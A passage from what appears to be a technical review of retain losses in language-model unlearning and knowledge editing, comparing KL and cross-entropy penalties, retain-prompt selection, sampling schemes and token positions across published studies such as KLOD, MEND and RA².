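Several papers have compared the two common retain terms. *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (Tan, Qu and colleagues, 2025) added each to three forget losses, using Llama 2 7B and TOFU's questions about invented authors. *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined each with gradient ascent on TOFU and RWKU. *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) did the same using contracts between fictional companies.

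In the table, the forget score measures how much the model's answers overlap with the forgotten ones, so lower is better. A higher retain score is better, but its definition varies between tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Test | Forget, cross-entropy | Forget, KL | Retain, cross-entropy | Retain, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, gradient ascent | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
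| Tan and colleagues, NPO | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Tan and colleagues, inverted hinge loss | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Li and colleagues, RWKU, Llama 2 7B | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Li and colleagues, TOFU, Llama 2 7B | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Li and colleagues, TOFU, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Qiu and colleagues, one contract, Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

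In four of the seven rows, the KL term preserved more and produced less forgetting than cross-entropy, as a larger penalty weight would also do. The RWKU row is consistent with KL acting like a larger weight. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.68 on the forget questions and 0.69 on related ones. For each point it then lost on the forget questions, it lost 0.55 points on related questions with cross-entropy and 0.54 with KL, so the two terms gave nearly the same trade-off at different amounts of forgetting.

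The other rows are harder to interpret. On TOFU, Li and colleagues trained for three epochs with cross-entropy but six with KL, at the same learning rate. In the first row, KL had almost no effect, as gradient ascent scored 0.23 on the retained authors without a retain term and 0.24 with KL. A weight that suits cross-entropy may be far too small for KL, whose gradient starts at zero.

Qiu and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each method and still found that KL often left the forget score above 0.5. They suggest that KL preserves the relations between data points, which makes each point harder to forget. That is plausible for contracts that share companies, since the reference model's predictions about one contract may depend on what it learned from another. But none of these rows has the two terms at equal forgetting, so we can't conclude from them that either term is better in general.

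### Unlearning without a retain set

The original training data may be unavailable or too sensitive to keep. *AIM* replaces the data with a stored Fisher matrix, which contains the information about retained behavior that the method would otherwise get from the data. Li and colleagues generate the data from the model itself. Starting from a person's name, their method repeatedly prompts the model for what it has memorized, then turns the answers into a forget set of questions about that person and a retain set of questions about related people.

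Training only on refusals also needs no retain set, but it may remove little knowledge. In the RWKU test in *Unlearning That Lasts*, refusal training barely changed accuracy on related questions. However, the model could still complete 89.1 percent of the sentences about the people it was meant to forget, down from 91.0 percent.

Tan and colleagues train small adapters to direct attention away from the words that carry the forgotten facts. Even without a retain term, the model didn't collapse. Their full method adds a term that strengthens attention to important words in retained text. It scored 0.16 on the forgotten authors and 0.76 on the retained ones, better than any combination in the table above.

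### Can retention revive forgotten knowledge?

Tan and colleagues argue that cross-entropy and KL retain terms can reactivate knowledge that the forget loss has suppressed. In their tests, adding either term raised the forget score for every forget loss. The score rose most for the inverted hinge loss, which replaces the forgotten token with a likely alternative. It went from 0.25 to 0.52 with cross-entropy and to 0.47 with KL. The forgotten tokens also returned more often to the model's five most likely predictions.

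These figures don't show that the models recovered anything they had forgotten. The two losses acted together throughout training, so the retain term may have prevented some of the forgetting. Testing for recovery requires finishing the unlearning and then training on retained text alone, as *Unlearning That Lasts* did with models that had gone through 400 steps of unlearning.

| Method | Forget questions answered after unlearning | After training on general facts | After training on the retain set |
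|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| KL for both terms | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 1% | 3% | 3% |

So retained text can revive forgotten answers that it doesn't contain. General facts unrelated to either set revived nearly as many, which suggests that the weakness lies mainly in how the model forgot. *Unlearning Isn’t Deletion* (2025) likewise found that brief fine-tuning often restores the original behavior, because the model's internal features survive even when its output has collapsed. *RepSelect* argues that changing representations shared by the forget and retain sets makes unlearning both damaging and easy to reverse.

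The Wexcombe example shows how this can happen. Unlearning with no retain term gives a = b = 2 and an 88 percent chance of "unknown" for the museum. Later training that restores the library's answer brings a back to zero, and the museum's chance of "unknown" falls to 50 percent. If the forgetting had gone entirely into b, the same training would have changed nothing. A retain term that works during unlearning should therefore make revival less likely.

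JensUn's results are consistent with this, but only after long unlearning. With 200 steps of unlearning instead of 400, the model answered 23 percent of the forget questions correctly after training on the retain set. A retain term alone is not enough, since gradient difference and the KL method both had one and their forgetting was still largely reversed.

### Less entangled models

If shared features cause the conflict, unlearning should be easier when the forget and retain sets share fewer features in the model. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) found that all the algorithms it tested did worse when the model represented the two sets similarly. But it compared different choices of data, which may also have differed in other ways.

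In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept the data and algorithms fixed and varied the model. They trained six language models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up about 3.7 percent of the text. During some training steps, biology articles could update only a small group of parameters: one in 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in each layer. On a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched that group off so that the rest of the model learned to work without it. The share of training steps under these rules ranged from 0 to 100 percent across the six models. The larger the share, the further apart a model's hidden activations for biology and other subjects were.

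The researchers then used three methods to make each model forget biology. Weighted gradient ascent uses cross-entropy on retained text and focuses its forgetting on tokens the model predicts confidently. Weight divergence regularization uses the same retain term but pushes the weights away from their starting values. RMU uses activation distance.

With either weighted gradient ascent or RMU, raising the loss on biology by 0.4 increased the retain loss about 4 times less in the most disentangled models than in the most entangled one. With weight divergence regularization, the increase was 1.3 times less, and the standard errors overlapped. For every model, RMU increased the retain loss by about a hundredth as much as weight divergence regularization did, so RMU's fourfold reduction is small in absolute terms.

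Medicine, chemistry and earth science were in neither the forget set nor the retain set, and unlearning damaged performance on them more than on the retained subjects. Disentangled models did better on these three subjects under the two cross-entropy methods, but the RMU results were less clear.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may have changed things other than entanglement. The retained subjects also moved apart from the sciences close to biology, though three to four times less than from biology itself. None of the three methods uses a KL retain term, so it is untested how much disentanglement would help a method that does.

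## Choose the retain prompts

A retain penalty measures change only on the prompts in the retain set. If moving the parameters in some direction doesn't change the model's outputs on those prompts, the penalty doesn't limit movement in that direction. The same movement may still change the model's answers to other prompts.

### Damage collects in unprotected directions

In the Wexcombe editing example, the number a affects the answers about both the museum and the library, while b affects only the answer about the museum. Suppose b also affects the answer about the Wexcombe Gallery, which, like the library, stays in Leeds. The table shows where training ends when the penalty weight is 1 and the target loss is the cross-entropy against the swapped probabilities.

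| Retain prompts | a, b | "York", museum | "York", library | "York", gallery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 2 | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| Library | 0, 4 | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| Library and gallery | 1.5, 1.5 | 75% | 39% | 39% |

With only the library in the retain set, the whole edit moves into b. The gallery's answer is then further off than with no penalty at all, but the training log doesn't show this because the KL on the retain set is zero. Adding the gallery to the retain set weakens the edit, because the edit conflicts with its neighbours.

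In a real model, few directions are completely harmless to every retain prompt, but many increase the KL penalty only slightly because the Fisher matrix gives them little weight. Interventions with more parameters have more of these directions. To second order, one token position can constrain at most as many directions as the vocabulary has tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a retain set of 10,000 positions constrains at most 1.3 billion directions, so an update to 8 billion weights has at least 6.7 billion unconstrained directions. A steering vector has only a few thousand directions in total.

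Even a complete retain set can leave inputs unprotected. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, proved this for logistic regression with at least as many features as training examples. They gave the examples to be forgotten random labels and kept training on the correct labels of all the others. In the limit, the model agrees on every retained example with a model retrained without the forgotten ones. A new input x can differ, however. If x splits into a combination of retained examples and a combination of forgotten ones, x = x_R + x_F, the unlearned model's logit is

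$$\theta_{\text{retrain}}\cdot x-\theta_{\text{retrain}}\cdot x_F$$

The random labels drive the logits of the forgotten examples to zero, so x_F contributes nothing, although the retrained model would give it some weight. The more an input resembles the forgotten examples, the larger the error can be. In a test on handwritten digits, deleting the 9s with random labels or gradient ascent reduced accuracy most on the digits whose representations were closest to 9. Dolgova and Stich conclude that a better retain set isn't enough and the targets on the forget set should change too. Their method takes those targets from a small network trained only on retained neighbours.

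### Topic, entity or wording

Neighbour prompts can resemble the target in several ways. If the forget set has questions about J. K. Rowling, a question about Mark Twain shares the topic, since both are writers, and one about Emma Watson, who starred in the Harry Potter films, concerns a related person. "When was Nelson Mandela born?" shares only the wording of a question about Rowling's birth. Some prompts used in fact editing are about the edited subject itself, like ROME's single "is a" prompt.

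Chang and Lee (2025) compared topic, related-person and same-wording questions in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* They made Llama 3 8B forget 150 questions about ten famous people, using gradient ascent, NPO, training towards "I don't know", and DPO, which trains the model to prefer a refusal to the original answer. They tuned all four to similar levels of forgetting. For the same-wording set, they masked names and dates and required an edit-distance similarity of at least 0.75, where 1 means identical. Questions in the other two sets scored 0.4 or less.

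They then used each set in turn as the retain set. The table gives the average fall in answer quality across the four methods with a KL retain term. Answer quality combines word overlap, similarity of meaning, probability and factual agreement.

| Retain set | Topic questions | Related people | Same wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 58% | 66% |
| Topic questions | 62% | 59% | 64% |
| Related people | 62% | 60% | 67% |
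| Same wording | 54% | 54% | 58% |

Without a retain term, the damage was greatest on the same-wording questions. Using these questions as the retain set reduced the damage to all three groups, while the other two retain sets barely helped. On same-wording questions, the same-wording set preserved 7.35 points more than the average of the other two with KL, and 14.7 points more with cross-entropy. Even with the best KL retain set, the model lost more than half of its answer quality.

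The evidence for wording is weaker on TOFU's invented authors, where Chang and Lee had only 34 questions of each kind. They write that scores fell more on same-wording questions here too, but their detailed results show larger drops on topic questions under three of the four methods (55 percent against 42 percent under DPO, for example) and a tie under NPO. They also used the same three sets for training and testing, so a retain set's score on its own kind of question may partly reflect memorized answers. Memorization can't explain why the same-wording set helped the other two groups.

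Questions with the same wording usually ask for the same kind of fact, such as a birth date, and the kind of fact may matter as much as the wording. When Chang and Lee paraphrased the questions, the extra damage to the same-wording group was still 5 points, down from about 8. Soligo and colleagues followed the same principle when they wrote retain prompts by moving each medical example into another field while keeping its structure.

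Topic and entity neighbours are at least slightly better retain prompts than generic text. Li and colleagues replaced the neighbour questions in their retain set with Wikipedia text and measured answers about related people, which had scored 0.6895 before unlearning. With KL, the score after unlearning was 0.6157 using neighbour questions and 0.6030 using Wikipedia text. With cross-entropy, the scores were 0.5835 and 0.5644. These gaps of 1.3 and 1.9 points are small, and the scores are averages over only eight forgotten people, with no error bars. The Wikipedia runs also forgot slightly more, by 0.5 and 0.3 points, which would explain a little of the difference. Generic text might be an acceptable substitute for someone with no time to write neighbour questions.

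Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2026), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, tested as retain prompts the neighbours of 20 little-known people with Wikipedia pages. For Benedetto Varchi, a historian born in Florence, direct neighbours are facts about things his page links to, such as Florence, and indirect neighbours are facts about other historians. Under gradient difference, answer quality on a mixed test set fell from 0.73 to 0.34 with direct neighbours, to 0.65 with indirect ones and to 0.55 with a balanced mixture. Under NPO and DPO, it stayed between 0.69 and 0.79 with all three.

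Bushipaka and colleagues recommend a diverse retain set, but the mixture wasn't clearly better than indirect neighbours alone. The indirect set was also more than twice as large as the direct one (1,437 questions against 657, counting general knowledge), so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of neighbour type.

### Harmless prompts near the removed topic

A model can keep its score on a general benchmark and still fail harmless questions that mention the removed topic. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr 7B, using WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain data. They gave the model MMLU questions in three forms: unchanged, with content from the forgotten area inserted, and with a question from WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark, placed in front. They scored only the answer to the harmless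 MMLU question. The table gives each unlearning method's accuracy, averaged over ten runs. RMU-LAT is RMU with adversarial training.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | MMLU with inserted content | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7% | 58.1% | 61.1% | 55.9% |
| RMU | 28.6% | 56.5% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| RMU-LAT | 30.6% | 57.5% | 46.7% | 24.5% |
| RA² | 29.8% | 56.6% | 56.9% | 42.2% |

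RMU-LAT lost less than one point on ordinary MMLU, but its answers after a WMDP question were no better than random guessing, which scores 25 percent on these tests. Ling and colleagues also asked which pigment makes plants green. Both RMU models answered "chlorophyll" to the plain question but produced gibberish when it followed a preface about biosecurity review.

RMU pushes activations in a random direction, which leaves the later layers unable to process them usefully. A harmless prompt that mentions the forgotten area can trigger the same shift. RA² moves the forget-token activations towards ones that ordinary text produces. It collects activations from retained text, selects 5,000 that lie far apart, and pulls each forget token's activation towards the three nearest. An activation-distance term like RMU's, applied one layer higher, protects the retained text.

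The direction of the push made most of the difference. When Ling and colleagues reversed it, the model forgot roughly as much and scored 57.1 percent on MMLU, but only 24.0 percent after a WMDP question. Reducing the retain weight from 260 to 80 lowered the MMLU score by 1.3 points, while accuracy after a WMDP question fell from 43.0 to 29.3 percent. Someone who tuned the retain term on MMLU alone could easily miss the drop after WMDP questions.

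RA² still causes considerable damage, and its advantage depends on its strength setting. Raising the strength by a third improved forgetting by 2.5 points but cut accuracy after a WMDP question from 44.6 to 32.6 percent. Plain NPO, which Ling and colleagues tested in a separate comparison, scored 45.3 percent on that test with similar forgetting, but its MMLU score was lower, at 54.2 percent. On Qwen3-8B, RA² beat RMU on all three forms of MMLU but lost 22 points after a WMDP question.

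WikiText rarely contains a harmless question right after a hazardous one, so a retain term on WikiText does little to preserve the model's answer to the harmless question. Adding such prompts to the retain set and penalizing changes only in that answer would address this more directly.

### How many prompts

Ling and colleagues also cut the retain data from 500 WikiText examples to 25, repeating those 25 to keep the total number shown to the model the same.

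| Retain examples | MMLU | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56.6% | 41.8% |
| 250 | 52.9% | 44.2% |
| 100 | 55.9% | 52.0% |
| 50 | 54.9% | 50.1% |
| 25 | 56.0% | 51.8% |

MMLU scores didn't decline steadily, and the smallest set did almost as well as the largest. The rise in the last column may be a benefit of small retain sets, or it may only mean that the model forgot less. Ling and colleagues give no WMDP scores for these runs, so we can't tell which. When they varied the strength of RA², accuracy after a WMDP question exceeded 50 percent only at settings where the model still answered about half of the WMDP questions correctly.

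Twenty-five passages may be enough to preserve general ability because varied text repeatedly exercises the same broad skills. A few examples are unlikely to cover neighbours, which are more specific. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that a convolutional network needed its full retain set of 35,000 examples to match a retrained model. This doesn't conflict with the 25-passage result, because matching a retrained model is harder than keeping a benchmark score.

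### Which prompts to sample, and how often

Most unlearning code pairs forget examples with retain examples at each step. In 1:1 sampling, an epoch has one pair per forget example. In cyclic sampling, an epoch covers the whole retain set and repeats the forget examples as needed. Bushipaka and colleagues compared the two on Llama 3.1 8B with 98 forget questions and 1,801 retain questions, training for four epochs. They also tested a modular scheme, which pairs questions about each forgotten person with retain questions related to that person. In each cell, the first number measures forgetting and the second measures answer quality on the test set. Higher is better for both.

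| Sampling | Gradient difference | DPO | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.30 / 0.73 | 0.30 / 0.73 | 0.30 / 0.73 |
| 1:1, random | 0.35 / 0.73 | 0.36 / 0.71 | 0.35 / 0.72 |
| Cyclic | 0.97 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.63 / 0.78 |
| Modular | 0.89 / 0.70 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.65 / 0.79 |

The paper concludes that 1:1 sampling works poorly, but the 1:1 runs also had far less training. With batches of eight, four epochs give 49 optimizer steps under 1:1 sampling and about 900 under cyclic sampling. In a footnote, the paper reports that extending 1:1 sampling with DPO to 100 epochs, or about 1,225 steps, brought the scores to 0.79 and 0.78. That is close to the modular result, so the number of steps probably explains most of the gap. The modular scheme has a clear advantage over cyclic sampling only under DPO.

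Another option is to draw the most vulnerable retain prompts more often. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, found that retained answers changed more when the prompts' hidden representations were closer to the forget set. Their adaptive neighbourhood sampling ranks the retain examples by this distance, with the closest first, and gives each the weight

$$w=1+\beta\,\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{\text{rank}}{\lceil \alpha N\rceil}\right)$$

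where N is the number of retain examples, α is the fraction that gets extra weight and β sets how much. The chance of drawing an example is proportional to w. With N = 1,000, α = 0.2 and β = 4, for instance, the nearest 200 examples make up 43 percent of draws instead of 20 percent. More distant examples keep a weight of 1, so generic text never drops out of training. The distances hardly changed during training, so one calculation beforehand was enough.

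Xu and colleagues added this sampling to a reinforcement learning method for unlearning and tested it on Llama 3 8B. The score on neighbouring facts rose from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, while the forget score changed by half a point or less. The original model scored 87.6, so most of the damage remained. The retain term was a reward for correct answers, not a KL penalty, but the sampling rule doesn't depend on which is used.

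Sampling near the forget set strengthens protection where damage is most likely, but it may leave other directions unprotected. Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, aim for broader coverage. They compute the gradient of the ordinary prediction loss on each candidate example and remove its component along the forget gradient. They then cluster the remaining gradients and pick a few examples from each cluster whose combined gradient approximates the cluster's average. This keeps one common type of text from filling the retain set. They report better general performance in most settings than methods that pick the examples least similar to the forget set. Because the projection removes whatever a prompt's gradient shares with the forget gradient, the method could still miss vulnerable prompts near the forget set, so it seems better suited to choosing the generic part of a retain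 set.

### Selecting prompts that oppose a side effect

If the likely side effect is known, the best retain prompts are those on which it would change the model's predictions most. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* applies this idea to models fine-tuned on bad code or bad legal, medical or security advice. It compares a KL penalty, a penalty on the squared distance between hidden activations, and interleaving, which adds ordinary harmless conversations to the training data, equal to 5 percent of the fine-tuning set.

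To select conversations, the researchers deliberately trained several misaligned models on other datasets. For each conversation, they computed the average loss per answer token under these models, L_mis, and under the original model, L_ref, and ranked the conversations by

$$s=\frac{L_{\text{mis}}-L_{\text{ref}}}{L_{\text{ref}}+\varepsilon}$$

where ε keeps very small values of L_ref from dominating. A high score means that becoming misaligned makes the harmless answer much less likely, so training on that answer pushes against misalignment. Many of the top conversations were refusals, which made the model less coherent on general questions. The researchers therefore removed answers with words such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the start.

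The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B averaged over the four datasets. The fine-tuning was supposed to teach misalignment within the field, so a good defence leaves that misalignment high.

| Method | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, within the field | Incoherent, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Activation distance | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
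| Interleaving, random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Interleaving, selected | 2.3% | 36.4% | 17.0% |
| Interleaving, selected, no refusals | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The KL penalty reduced general misalignment but also almost halved what the model learned within the field, probably because the researchers computed it on the fine-tuning examples themselves. The penalty therefore worked against the answers that the main loss was training the model to give. Soligo and colleagues computed their KL penalty on separate prompts from other fields, and their model still learned to give bad medical advice. So the first researchers' comparison doesn't show that interleaving is better than KL on a well-chosen retain set.

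Selection beat random sampling only after refusals were removed. Each score comes from a single run, so the difference between 2.2 and 1.0 percent could be partly due to chance. It is more surprising that random interleaving worked, because Soligo and colleagues had found that mixing in good advice from other fields prevented broad misalignment only when the good advice greatly outnumbered the bad. General conversations may work better because they resemble the general test questions, though the two studies also used different models and data.

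The same study measured the effect on harmless learning. In one task, the model had to simplify algebra after the researchers swapped the meanings of the operators, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38 percent accuracy on the three swapped versions, and interleaving did about as well. With the KL penalty, accuracy never exceeded 1 percent. The original model gives the newly correct answers very little probability, so learning them sharply increases a KL penalty computed on those same examples.

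On more realistic tasks, there was little or no such loss. The model answered 44.6 percent of questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, correctly with the KL penalty and 41.6 percent without it. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, the penalty reduced accuracy from 90.7 to 87.7 percent, while interleaving 5 percent ordinary conversations gave 91.3 percent.

### A procedure for building the set

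The steps below combine these findings. The ranking in steps 1 and 6 follows from the argument about unprotected directions, but the studies above don't test it directly.

1. Train the intervention once without a retain penalty. Run the original and changed models on a large, varied pool of prompts and rank the prompts by KL. Those at the top are the first candidates for the retain set.

2. Write neighbour prompts, since a general pool may contain few. For the Wexcombe Museum, these should include other buildings in the same sentence pattern, other facts about the museum, and questions that mention the museum before asking about something else. Add generic text and ordinary conversations. A few hundred neighbours is a reasonable start, with variety more important than the exact number.

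3. Remove any prompt whose answer ought to change. If the museum moves to York, its postcode and nearest railway station should change too.

4. Set aside test prompts before training, and split them by group. All prompts about one building, or all prompts from one sentence pattern, should go to the same side, because near-copies of the training prompts make a test too easy. Keep at least one kind of neighbour entirely for testing, to check whether protection extends beyond the kinds in the retain set.

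5. Draw neighbours more often than their share of the retain set, but include some generic text throughout training. When comparing sampling schemes, give each the same number of optimizer steps.

6. Train with the penalty, then repeat the ranking on a fresh pool. Damage may have moved, as it did from the library to the gallery. If a test group does badly, add prompts of that kind to the retain set and write new ones for the next test, because the old ones have now influenced the choice of training data.

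## Choose the token positions and layers where change is measured

A penalty has to compare the two models at particular token positions in each retain text. The model predicts the next token at every position, so in "The Wexcombe Library is in the city of Leeds", it predicts "Leeds" at "of". The last prompt token, "of", is therefore also the first answer position. At earlier positions, the model predicts other parts of the prompt, such as "city" after "the".

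### What each position misses

| Where the penalty measures change | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | Everything after the reply's first token | One prediction per text |
| Every prompt token before the last | Changes in the answer | One pass, no replies needed |
| Answer tokens of a supplied reply | Drift in contexts that only the changed model would write | One pass, plus a stock of replies |
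| Answer tokens the changed model generates | Good replies the changed model no longer gives | New replies after every update |
| Hidden activations at one layer | Damage that later layers add | A pass that can stop at that layer |

Measuring change only at the last prompt token works for one-word answers. In a longer reply, the original and modified models may both start with "The" and name different cities six words later, which this measurement would miss.

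At the earlier prompt positions, the penalty compares the two models' predictions of the user's next word. These predictions matter little in themselves, but later tokens attend to these positions, so a change there can still affect the reply. Prompts are often longer than answers, so averaging over both can hide a change in the answer. If the KL divergence is 0 at 19 prompt positions and 1 nat at the single answer position, the average is only 0.05 nats. Averaging the prompt and the answer separately avoids this.

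For longer replies, a good default is to generate them once with the reference model, as Wollschläger and colleagues did, and measure KL at every token of the reply.

Measuring change at fewer token positions saves more memory than time. The transformer still has to compute activations at earlier positions, and skipping the output layer there saves little time because that layer accounts for only about 7 percent of the arithmetic in Llama 3 8B.

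### MEND and the answer-only penalty

MEND, the editor in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, is an early example of a KL penalty restricted to answer tokens. It trains a network to turn the gradient for one fact into a weight update. The training loss is 0.1 times the edit loss plus a locality loss, which for question answering is

$$L_{\text{loc}}=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\,\|\,p_{\text{edited}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\big)$$

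Here x is a randomly chosen question, such as which fictional work Dennis Rickman belongs to, and y is the dataset's answer, *EastEnders*. MEND compares the models only at the tokens of y, because an exact KL between their answers would require summing over every possible answer, which quickly takes too much computation. Sampling answers from the model would be more principled, according to the paper, but using the dataset's answers takes less computation, and they resemble what the model would produce.

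The architecture also limits where MEND can measure KL. The question-answering models, T5 and BART, process the question with an encoder that doesn't predict the next token, so there are no distributions to compare at the question's tokens. GPT models predict the next token at every position, and for them MEND measures KL at every token of a retained passage.

The paper also tested a KL penalty in ordinary fine-tuning, with a new retained example at each step.

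| Model and task | Edit success, no KL | Edit success, KL | Damage, no KL | Damage, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B, text | 55% | 40% | 0.195 | 0.026 |
| GPT-J 6B, text | 80% | 36% | 0.125 | 0.109 |
| T5 2.8B, questions | 58% | 55% | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| T5 11B, questions | 87% | 85% | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

For text, damage is the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For questions, it is the fall in accuracy, expressed as a fraction. The penalty on all tokens reduced the damage but also greatly reduced edit success. The answer-only penalty can't be judged from these results, because fine-tuning did almost no measurable damage to question answering even without it.

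The choice of positions also cannot make up for easy retain prompts. After MEND edited a T5 model to say that Opel makes the Astra, the model also named Opel as the maker of the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf. The MEND paper suggests using harder locality examples.

### KLOD: penalizing drift on the edit prompts

*KLOD* measures drift on the edit prompts instead of using retain prompts. Some of the change on edit prompts is intentional, so *KLOD* treats prompt and answer positions differently.

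At prompt positions, the penalty is the ordinary reference-to-edited KL over the whole vocabulary. At answer positions, the method removes the target token from both distributions, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and computes the KL between the results. If the target has several tokens, the method removes each one at the position that predicts it. It averages the KL separately over prompt and answer positions and gives each average its own weight.

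The next table shows why the target has to be left out. Suppose the museum prompt has three possible completions, and an edit raises "York" from 10 to 85 percent.

| Model | "Leeds" | "Hull" | "York" | Full KL | KL without "York" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Clean edit | 11.7% | 3.3% | 85% | 1.40 | 0 |
| Edit that also swaps the other two | 3.3% | 11.7% | 85% | 2.02 | 0.70 |

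The clean edit keeps "Leeds" and "Hull" in their old proportion, yet the full KL charges it 1.40 nats. The full KL splits exactly into two parts. With t for the target token and P₋ₜ and Q₋ₜ for the rescaled distributions without it,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\underbrace{P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}+(1-P(t))\log\frac{1-P(t)}{1-Q(t)}}_{\text{the intended change}}+(1-P(t))\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{-t}\|Q_{-t})$$

*KLOD* drops the first part and keeps the KL from the second. With cross-entropy as the target loss and a weight of 0.6 on the full KL, the two gradients balance when the probability of "York" reaches 66 percent, and training stops there. *KLOD* leaves out the target, so its penalty has no gradient on the logit of "York".

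The target loss in *KLOD* differs from cross-entropy as well. It is

$$\max\left(0,\;\log\frac{0.85}{0.15}-\log\frac{Q(t)}{1-Q(t)}\right)$$

so it pushes the target's probability up until it reaches 85 percent and then switches off. Cross-entropy would keep pushing towards 100 percent, but with less and less force.

### What each KLOD term contributes

The researchers trained 3,000 edits together on Llama3-8B, changing one MLP matrix at layer 22. The edits came from either CounterFact or the question-answering dataset ZsRE. The table gives the percentage of tokens the edited model predicted correctly on rephrased edit prompts, its locality on unrelated prompts, and its average score on five general benchmarks, which was 62.11 before editing.

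| Penalty | CounterFact, rephrased | CounterFact, locality | CounterFact, benchmarks | ZsRE, rephrased | ZsRE, locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer terms | 47.37 | 44.75 | 60.77 | 86.85 | 86.47 |
| Answer term only | 52.05 | 41.30 | 60.70 | 88.67 | 81.26 |
| Full KL at the answer only | 53.72 | 32.90 | 57.72 | – | – |
| Prompt term only | 52.70 | 9.15 | 60.78 | 87.99 | 82.09 |
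| Neither | 61.73 | 2.02 | 44.24 | 89.25 | 50.93 |

On CounterFact, removing the answer term lowers locality from 44.75 to 9.15 but doesn't change the benchmark average, so someone who checked only the benchmarks would conclude that the prompt term was enough. Removing the prompt term lowers locality by only 3.45 points. That difference is less certain, because three runs of the full method with different random seeds had a standard deviation of about 2 points.

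Replacing the answer term with full KL lowered locality from 41.30 to 32.90. With cross-entropy as the target loss, the same replacement lowered it from 26.77 to 22.55. In every version, the edits still succeeded more than 99 percent of the time on the original prompts, so the conflict between full KL and the edit shows up as side effects. One possible reason, which the researchers didn't test, is that full KL keeps lowering the target's probability, which reactivates the target loss, so the two losses keep changing the weights.

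On ZsRE, either term alone brings locality above 81, and using both adds about five points. CounterFact has many more new answers to which the model assigned a very low probability before editing. When the CounterFact edits are split into quarters by this probability, adding the answer term raises locality by 45.7 points in the lowest quarter and 33.3 points in the highest. ZsRE shows no such trend, so the difference in starting probabilities only partly explains the contrast between the datasets.

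Most of the changed predictions on unrelated prompts switched to tokens outside the edit's new answer. With neither term, 98 percent of predictions on CounterFact's unrelated prompts changed, but only 19 percent switched to a token from the new answer. With both terms, the figures were 55 and 12 percent. On ZsRE, almost no predictions switched to a token from the new answer. A test that checks only whether the new answer appears on unrelated prompts would miss most of the unwanted changes.

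The higher locality comes partly from weaker edits, since the score on rephrased prompts falls from 61.73 to 47.37. Raising the 85 percent threshold to almost 100 percent allows a fairer comparison. *KLOD* then scores 62.35 on rephrased prompts and 19.48 on locality with both terms, against 61.73 and 2.02 with neither. When success on rephrased prompts is about equal, the gain in locality is about 17 points instead of 43.

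The method also improved locality on other models and data, by varying amounts. On Qwen2.5-7B, locality after 3,000 CounterFact edits was 29.45, compared with 8.13 for plain cross-entropy, and the score on rephrased prompts rose from 55.20 to 68.10. On Llama3-8B, locality on a third dataset, WikiBigEdit, was 56.30, compared with 35.22. The penalty roughly doubled the editing time on CounterFact, from 0.16 to 0.37 seconds per edit on Llama3-8B, because training requires the reference model's predictions.

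### Why drift on the edit prompts matters elsewhere

In the *KLOD* experiments, models trained with a penalty on edit prompts also drifted less on other prompts than models trained with plain cross-entropy. On CounterFact's unrelated prompts, the average KL at answer positions was 1.13 nats with the penalty and 10.14 without it. At prompt positions, it was 0.14 with the penalty and 2.48 without it.

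Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found a similar connection when they trained models on new tasks. They trained a small network to recognize clothing and to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, then continued training on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many output distributions were equally accurate. The reference-to-edited KL on the digits predicted the loss of accuracy on clothing with an R² of 0.96. In language models trained on mathematics, science questions and tool use, R² was 0.71.

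In the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which fully accurate labels were closest in KL to the original model's predictions. Training on those labels caused the least forgetting of any method they tried, including reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because they chose the labels to keep KL low and forgetting fell.

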